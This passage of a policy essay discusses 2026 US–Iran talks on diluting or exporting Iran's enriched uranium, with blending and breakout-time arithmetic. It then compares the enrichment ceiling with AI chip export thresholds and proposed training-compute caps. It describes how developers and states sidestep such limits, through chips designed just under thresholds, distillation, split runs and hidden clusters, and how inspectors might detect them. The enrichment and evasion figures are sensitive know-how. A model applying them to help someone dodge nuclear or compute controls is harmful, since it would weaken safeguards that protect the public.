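American critics attacked the memorandum at once. Stricker, an analyst who follows Iran's nuclear programme, told Fortune (2026) that Iran had "basically put its wish list" into it. Critics also thought dilution would be of little use without stricter monitoring, and they were right about the monitoring. Within a week, the IAEA's head said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, and Tehran replied that they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Dilution could not be supervised without inspectors at those sites.

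The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* notes that the text also declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Araghchi, by then foreign minister, later said fighting had resumed fifteen days after the agreement. No report shows that anyone diluted uranium under the agreement.

### What the two sides have offered since July

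*Trump says no talks taking place or planned with Iran* (Oduah, 2026) reports that on 18 August Trump said no talks were under way or planned and the blockade remained in force. The American position seemed to soften on 6 October, when Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, a weaker demand than zero enrichment, though Murphy comments that exactly what Vance meant is unclear.

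Iran sent a nuclear proposal to the US through Qatar at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The only source is an unnamed senior Iranian official, who gave no details but said Iran would discuss the proposal only after Washington met seven demands. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the proposal contains an enrichment level.

The seven demands do not concern uranium. Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026) lists them:

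- an end to the fighting on all fronts
- sanctions relief
- an end to the blockade
- a mechanism for traffic through the Strait of Hormuz
- compensation for war damage
- the release of frozen assets
- an end to threats

Iran has offered to restart talks within two days of the United States meeting its conditions, instead of the seven days it first proposed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some of those conditions "outrageous and ridiculous", and on 9 November Iran's foreign ministry defended the offer as the most reasonable one available, according to Reuters' *Iran defends two-day proposal for peace talks after US rejects conditions* (2026). Washington wants nuclear questions in the first round of any talks. A dispute over the order of the exchange also wrecked the 2009 fuel swap.

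The same day, Al Arabiya reported, citing unnamed sources, that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed limiting Iran's enrichment to 3.67 percent. According to Sputnik's summary of the report, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), Iran would also lower the enrichment of its 60 percent stock, possibly with a third country's help, and the United States could release $6 billion to $9 billion of Iranian assets. Negotiators were still working out what inspectors would be allowed to do.

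Two reports give good reason for caution about this plan. On 15 November the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that the two governments were discussing limits on enrichment or had discussed nuclear details at all (Лаврентьева, 2026, *Вашингтон и Тегеран сейчас не обсуждают ограничение обогащения урана*). A few days later Al Arabiya itself reported a deadlock, and said that Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stock and never resume enrichment (Webindia123, 2026, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*). A permitted level of 3.67 percent would contradict the second guarantee. If both reports are accurate, the plan came from the mediators and the United States had not accepted it.

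Araghchi has said publicly that Iran is willing to negotiate over its 60 percent uranium but will not send it abroad, and that he believes a "fair formula" on enrichment is possible within a wider settlement. In early December Trump said the United States was no longer seeking a deal. On 6 December Araghchi repeated that Iran was ready for diplomacy or renewed confrontation, and would quickly reopen the Strait of Hormuz if Washington met its demands, according to Press TV's *Iran ready to swiftly reopen Strait of Hormuz if US meets demands* (2026). As of that date, no agreed text set a ceiling for Iran's future enrichment.

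### Diluting 440.9 kg

The blending equation gives the size of the job. To bring 1 kg of 60 percent uranium down to 3.67 percent with natural uranium takes:

(0.60 − 0.0367) / (0.0367 − 0.00711) = 19.0 kg

Diluting 440.9 kg to 3.67 percent would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 8.8 tonnes of diluted uranium. This would comply with the old enrichment ceiling, but it would be nearly 44 times the 202.8 kg stock that the 2015 deal allowed Iran.

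Since the memorandum set no target level, the table shows four possible results for the same 440.9 kg. The last two columns give the work and time needed for one bomb's worth, again assuming a plant that does 4,500 SWU a year.

| Final level | Natural uranium added | Product | Work left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (no dilution) | none | 0.44 tonnes | 114 SWU | 9 days |
| 20 percent | 0.9 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 433 SWU | 5 weeks |
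| 5 percent | 5.7 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes | 1,197 SWU | 3.2 months |
| 3.67 percent | 8.4 tonnes | 8.8 tonnes | 1,457 SWU | 3.9 months |

In every row, the uranium would still be enough for about ten bombs, but enriching the 3.67 percent mixture again would take about 14,000 SWU, which is three years' output of the plant the 2015 deal allowed. Iran lost at most 435 SWU of enrichment work in the 2014 dilution.

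Diluting Iran's 60 percent uranium to 3.67 percent would delay a bomb by more at a small secret plant than at a large one. A single cascade of 164 IR-1 centrifuges, like the one Iran tested in 2006, does about 146 SWU a year. It could make one bomb's worth in around nine months from 60 percent uranium, but would need ten years if it started with 3.67 percent uranium. Now that Iran's large plants are out of action, this difference is the strongest argument for diluting the stock soon, wherever that happens.

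Diluting the 60 percent uranium to the "lowest level possible", in al-Busaidi's phrase, would mean returning it to natural uranium. This would require mixing it with about 64 tonnes of depleted uranium, if the depleted uranium contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. That equals the waste left from making the 60 percent uranium, because the dilution reverses all of the enrichment.

Diluting the uranium on site would be hard. In 2014 Iran diluted its gas at the Natanz pilot plant, which the IAEA lists among seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material. Much of the 60 percent uranium is probably under rubble or in blocked tunnels. Somebody would have to dig out the cylinders, check them for damage and build a new blending line. The 440.9 kg of uranium amounts to 652 kg of UF6. Diluting it at the fastest rate of 2014, about 10 kg of gas a week, would take fifteen months.

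### Dilution or export?

Exporting the uranium would deprive Iran of the uranium-235 as well as the enrichment work put into it. To replace 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium from natural uranium, Iran would need about 55,000 SWU, or twelve years of output from the plant that the 2015 deal allowed, compared with three years to reverse the dilution. Export could also be completed in a few shipments, as in December 2015, and would leave nothing behind for inspectors to guard. While dropping the demand for export in June, Trump called the uranium "not very valuable stuff". He had a point commercially, since the enrichment work in it would cost about $11 million at around $200 per SWU, a typical price in 2025. But the uranium would save a state that wants a bomb years of enrichment.

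Exporting only the 60 percent uranium would leave Iran with other uranium that it could enrich further for bombs. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran also had 184.1 kg of 20 percent uranium, enough for one bomb, and about 6 tonnes enriched to as much as 5 percent, enough for roughly ten. With a plant of 4,500 SWU a year, Iran could turn the 20 percent uranium into its first bomb's worth in five weeks, whether the 60 percent uranium had been exported or diluted. Export or dilution would therefore have to cover the whole stock, which the phrase "stockpiled enriched material" is broad enough to include.

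If Iran diluted everything above 3.67 percent down to that level, it would have about 21 tonnes, more than 100 times the old limit and about a year's fuel for a large power reactor. The negotiators could have it made into fuel for Bushehr, but only with Russia's help, so most of the uranium would still have to go abroad. Araghchi has refused to export the 60 percent stock, but his reported remarks leave open whether Iran would export that uranium after diluting it.

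## Could AI be limited by the performance of a chip or the size of a training run?

Yes, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips by their performance. But a buyer can avoid a limit on single chips by combining many weaker ones, and the size of a training run is only one of the things that make an AI model capable. Reactor fuel provided a civilian level for Iran's enrichment ceiling, but neither AI limit has an obvious equivalent. There is also no good equivalent, for a trained model, of diluting enriched uranium.

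### What writers on AI have taken from Iran

Writers who cite Iran as a model for limiting AI mostly borrow the inspections or the breakout time, not the enrichment level. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, follows the 2015 deal most closely. It proposes a pause in AI development that would keep everyone two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, as the deal kept Iran about a year from a bomb. It calls a cap on the computation in a single training run "suboptimal" and favors a limit on capability, which the overseers could lower at any time.

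*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the IAEA as an example to follow because it uncovered Iran's undeclared plants in the early 2000s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the inspections under the 2015 deal as mostly standard methods that the IAEA used more often or at more kinds of site. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (Brundage) draws a more sober lesson from the June 2025 bombing, which happened even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran.

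Other writers compare computing with uranium in general. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training an AI model to enrichment and chips to uranium.

None of these arguments relies on the 3.67 percent ceiling, so the comparison below does not come from them. The comparison works better if a chip is matched with a centrifuge rather than with uranium, because a chip can do the same work repeatedly. FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measures effort, as separative work does in enrichment. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

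A limit on each chip's performance would resemble the part of the 2015 deal that held Iran's main plant to IR-1 centrifuges. Iran was developing the IR-8, which was reportedly 20 times as efficient, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A limit on the size of each training run would be closer to the enrichment ceiling, since it would restrict how much work can go into one product.

### The American chip rules

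In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. The rule applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The processing score is now called total processing performance (TPP):

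TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is about the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the score by quoting a different number format.

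Nvidia's older A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule restricted it. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was still legal because it reached only one of the rule's two thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US government thought chips like these could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

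The Bureau amended the rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Exceeding either threshold was now enough to trigger the restriction. The rule also created a lower tier of products that exporters could ship after notifying the Bureau, if it did not object. Export Compliance Daily reports that an official called the new parameters "a bright line restriction".

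| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956 and pass the first test. But the H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4, and each quarter would keep that density, which is more than three times the upper limit.

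Performance density is therefore the closest thing in the export rules to an enrichment level. Cutting a chip in half does not change its density, just as dividing a batch of 20 percent uranium does not change its enrichment. The comparison fails below a TPP of 1,600, where the density test does not apply. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall under neither test.

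Nvidia again designed a chip for the Chinese market, the H20, that fell just under the limits. Its TPP is 2,368 (the limit was 2,400) and its density is about 2.9 (the limit was 3.2). Nvidia kept the density down by switching off much of a full-sized chip. The H20 does arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but its memory is faster, and memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering questions. So the H20 was poor for training models but good for running them. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 too, and in July it said it would grant them.

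### From 4,800 to 21,000

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by allowing case-by-case review of licences for China if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

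The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has about 20,900. So the new threshold is just above the TPP of a chip the government had already decided to allow, much as 3.67 percent is just above the level Iran was already producing. In a little over two years, the TPP at which the United States would normally refuse an export licence for China more than quadrupled.

The January rule also limits quantity. For each type of chip, exporters may send China at most half the number they have shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves, but it may test only a sample of the chips.

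A limit on chip exports does not control who uses chips elsewhere. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Bureau responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must now check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department saw a high risk of diversion. Whether a company may ship a chip now depends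 on the destination and the customer as well as the chip's performance.

### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Developers can work around a weakened chip, but the difficulty depends on which part the manufacturer weakened. The H800, which has slow links to other chips, is an easy case. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was close to the best in the world. To cope with the slow links, its engineers assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data and restricted how far each piece of data had to travel. The 2022 limit therefore tied up at most about 15 percent of DeepSeek's processing units, though working around it also took a good deal of clever programming.

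The H20 is a more expensive substitute. It takes 6.7 H20s to do arithmetic as fast as one H100 or H800, and together they use 3.8 times the power, since each H20 draws 400 watts and each of the stronger chips draws 700. Training V3 in the same time would have taken about 13,700 H20s and 5.5 megawatts before cooling, instead of 1.4. The real number of chips would be higher because they have to combine their results at every step of training. One slow chip or link holds up all the others, and a larger group has more slow chips and links.

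A ceiling on chip performance would make a secret project easier for inspectors to find, because the project would have to be bigger and use more power. A secret enrichment plant likewise has to be bigger if its feed is less enriched. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Doing the same amount of computation with H20s would take about 38 megawatts.

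But enough H20s can together perform any computation that H100s can, whereas no amount of 3.67 percent uranium can explode until someone enriches it further. A limit on chip performance makes large computations slower and more expensive, but a buyer with enough money can still run them.

### Counting the work in a training run

A limit on the training run avoids this problem, because it counts operations regardless of which chips perform them.

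Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting text. The text comes in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it. So:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

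6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A second method starts from the hardware. The main training run took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The two methods agree if the chips averaged 35 percent of that speed. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and guessed an average of 30 to 50 percent would estimate a total of about 3 to 5 × 10^24 operations. That is accurate enough to tell a run of 10^24 from one of 10^25, but much less precise than for Iran's uranium, where inspectors could check enrichment to the second decimal place.

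### Thresholds that trigger duties, and ceilings

Existing laws use FLOP to decide who has to follow extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though it may contest the presumption. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies from 10^26 FLOP, including any later training, and requires safety disclosures and incident reports. Neither law limits the size of the model a company may train. A badly placed threshold either creates unnecessary paperwork or lets a risky model escape scrutiny.

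A ceiling would forbid the run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with one that November. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft has three limits:

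- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.
- It requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors on site.

Developers had already exceeded the first limit. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using those models. As precedents, Scher and colleagues point to two treaties older than the Iran deal, the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each and the 1922 naval treaty that limited the size of warships. Both had quality ceilings in the sense used here, since the limits applied to each test or ship.

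Koopmanschap and Barten collected the ceilings in three other proposals: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Rule or proposal | Extra duties, licensing or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None |
| California | 10^26 | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 |
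| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, the negotiators in Iran's case moved from 5 percent to 3.67.

All three proposals with a monitored level add something like the deal's cap on centrifuges. Aguirre would also limit a computer's speed to 10^20 operations a second, and *A Narrow Path* would limit it to 10^19. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take nearly four months at Aguirre's limit and more than three years at *A Narrow Path*'s. Scher and colleagues would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This assumes 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed, which is nearly three times the speed DeepSeek got from each H800, so the true times would probably be longer.

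### Why count FLOP at all?

The main argument for limiting training FLOP is that developers can estimate it before a run begins, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI says it would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, when it may be too late. Training FLOP also rises with cost and, roughly, with capability. Because training requires physical chips, outsiders can in principle check the total. MIRI cites Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) for the method.

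Most of the objections concern the word "roughly". Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the slower rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

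No invention will reduce the separative work needed to enrich uranium from 3.67 to 90 percent. But a FLOP ceiling left in place for fifteen years, like Iran's enrichment ceiling, would permit more capable AI by the end, because algorithms improve. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as this happens. Scher and colleagues would too, but they also want to ban much of the research that makes lowering it necessary. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and this ban is probably the hardest part of their treaty to enforce.

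Distillation gets around a ceiling without any new algorithm. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly written by R1, to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model solved 73 percent of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for a version that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error. Even if the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring. That total excludes the computation that went into R1. Distillation also left R1 intact, whereas a state that uses 20 percent uranium to enrich a weaker batch uses up the 20 percent uranium.

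Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, also weakens the link between FLOP and capability. The developer lets a finished model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When DeepSeek did this to V3 in early experiments for R1, its score on the same competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The training took roughly 100,000 chip-hours, under 4 percent of what V3 had needed. If the chips worked as efficiently as before, that was about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the draft treaty's limit for further training. A separate, lower limit for further training therefore makes sense, but this one may not be low enough.

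Models have also improved by doing more computation when they are used. A "reasoning" model may write thousands of words of working before it answers, and the user can pay for more. A limit on training doesn't count any of this computation. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous model already existed, controls would also have to cover the use of models, which would be much more invasive. Enrichment has no comparable problem, because a cylinder of 3.67 percent uranium stays at 3.67 percent in storage.

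A developer could also split a run among groups of chips that are each too small to need monitoring. A hundred groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no time communicating. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, but someone would have to detect it. In practice, slow connections make splitting a run harder, though less so for reinforcement learning, in which each computer can work on problems by itself and send back the results. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion parameters that it had trained this way on computers around the world.

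Splitting a run over time may be even easier. The draft applies its limit on further training to each run, so a developer could ask to do ten runs in a row, each just under 10^23 FLOP. The inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. California's law prevents this by adding the compute used in later training to the original total.

### Is there a civilian level?

Governments could defend Iran's 3.67 percent ceiling because it was based on the enrichment needed for reactor fuel. AI has no comparable level that is enough for civilian use, since almost any civilian application, from medicine to programming, benefits from a more capable model.

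The January 2026 chip limit is based on two products rather than on civilian need. MIRI calls its proposed training limit of 10^24 FLOP a best guess, and says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. The lower limits are easier to justify on civilian grounds, because ordinary people don't need to exceed them. Very few individuals own 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a hobbyist would not reach 10^22 FLOP by accident.

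The draft treaty's exceptions follow the Iranian pattern more closely. The 2015 deal supplied the Tehran Research Reactor with 20 percent uranium in small batches, and the treaty would let its technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The purpose of a training run is harder to check than that of reactor fuel. Uranium in a fuel plate is hard to use for anything else, but a large model trained for medicine may turn out to be good at much more.

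### How much more dangerous is the next step?

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 92 percent of the work needed to make it weapon-grade. By contrast, a developer who has completed a 10^24 FLOP training run and wants to do a 10^25 FLOP run still has at least 90 percent of the work to do, and usually all of it, because larger models are normally trained from scratch. If algorithms stayed the same, a ceiling on training FLOP would leave a violator further from the next level than the enrichment ceiling did.

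No one knows which level of chip performance or training-run size is dangerous, so a limit on either would not be reassuring. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI rises continuously, while a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. *AI breakout time* nevertheless argues that going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities will be quicker than going from 60 to 80, because AI models now help to develop their successors.

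The post presents this as a difference from uranium, because every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work. That is true for pounds enriched to the same level, but each further step towards weapon grade takes less work than the one before, which is what made the 20 percent stock alarming. If the post is right about AI, the two cases are more alike than it claims, and a ceiling well below the dangerous level would give more time in both. But in AI the steepness would come from what the models can do, which FLOP measure only roughly.

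The amount of hardware matters more than either curve. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and 10^26 in twelve days. Iran produced uranium enriched to 60 percent four days after announcing that it would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the breakout time is too short if the chips still exist, but answer that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty should be enough.

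### What would an inspector measure?

A limit on chip performance is easy to check. A laboratory can run a chip at full speed and compare the result with the permitted score, and a single chip above the limit proves a breach. The sampling in the January 2026 rule is much like taking a few grams from a cylinder of uranium.

Inspectors cannot measure the size of a training run from the trained model alone. They can count the model's parameters, but the total FLOP also depend on the number of training tokens, which the model file does not record. To check the total, inspectors need to know which chips the developer used and for how long, or to repeat parts of the training and compare the results. This is closer to accounting for a whole stock of uranium than to measuring the enrichment of one cylinder, so a limit on training runs lacks the main practical advantage of an enrichment ceiling.

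Accounting also works only for chips that inspectors know about. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with Scher and colleagues' assumption about speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Chance of being found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Good, unless the owner hides it |
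| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Poor; the cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Very poor; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They also report that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to an owner using public information. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

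A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to verify. A ban at 10^24 would not, because 1,000 hidden chips could break it in under two weeks, or in about five weeks at the speed DeepSeek achieved. MIRI concedes that its limits are hard to monitor but says it gave this little weight, because a limit high enough to check easily might also be high enough to allow a dangerous model. The negotiators of the Iran deal did not face this trade-off, because an inspector's detector works as well at 3.67 percent enrichment as at 20 percent.

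### What would dilution be?

For chips, the nearest equivalent is to disable part of each one. Nvidia already does this in the factory when it makes an H20 from a full-sized chip. Doing it to chips in use would mean physically destroying some of their circuits or changing their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Koopmanschap and Barten found firmware licensing and speed limits in several proposals. An owner who defeated a firmware lock would regain the chip's full performance at once, whereas Iran would have needed centrifuges and at least some time to re-enrich its diluted uranium. Scher and colleagues think secure controls could take two to five years to develop, and that owners could then fit them to existing chips in one to two years.

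Spreading chips out would also lower their concentration. If the owner of 1,000 networked H100s had to keep them in groups of 16 with slow connections, large training runs would become much harder. The draft treaty instead brings chips together in a few declared buildings so that inspectors can watch them, and it forbids owners to split up clusters to avoid the rules. Unlike diluted uranium, which is safer wherever it is, scattered chips are harder to find, and their owner can reconnect them.

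The comparison with Iran's uranium fits trained models worst. A developer can train a model to forget a subject, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, but a modest amount of further training often restores the knowledge. Deleting the model is more reliable, and *AI breakout time* suggests it for at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion corresponds to exporting uranium rather than diluting it, and it works only if the developer deletes every copy. Inspectors in Iran did not have this problem because uranium can't be copied.

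Open-weight models can no longer be deleted, because anyone can download them. *AI breakout time* accepts that destroying the leading models would set the world back only to the level of the best open one, a gap it put at six to eight months in September 2026. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves open models in use and limits only how much anyone may train them further.
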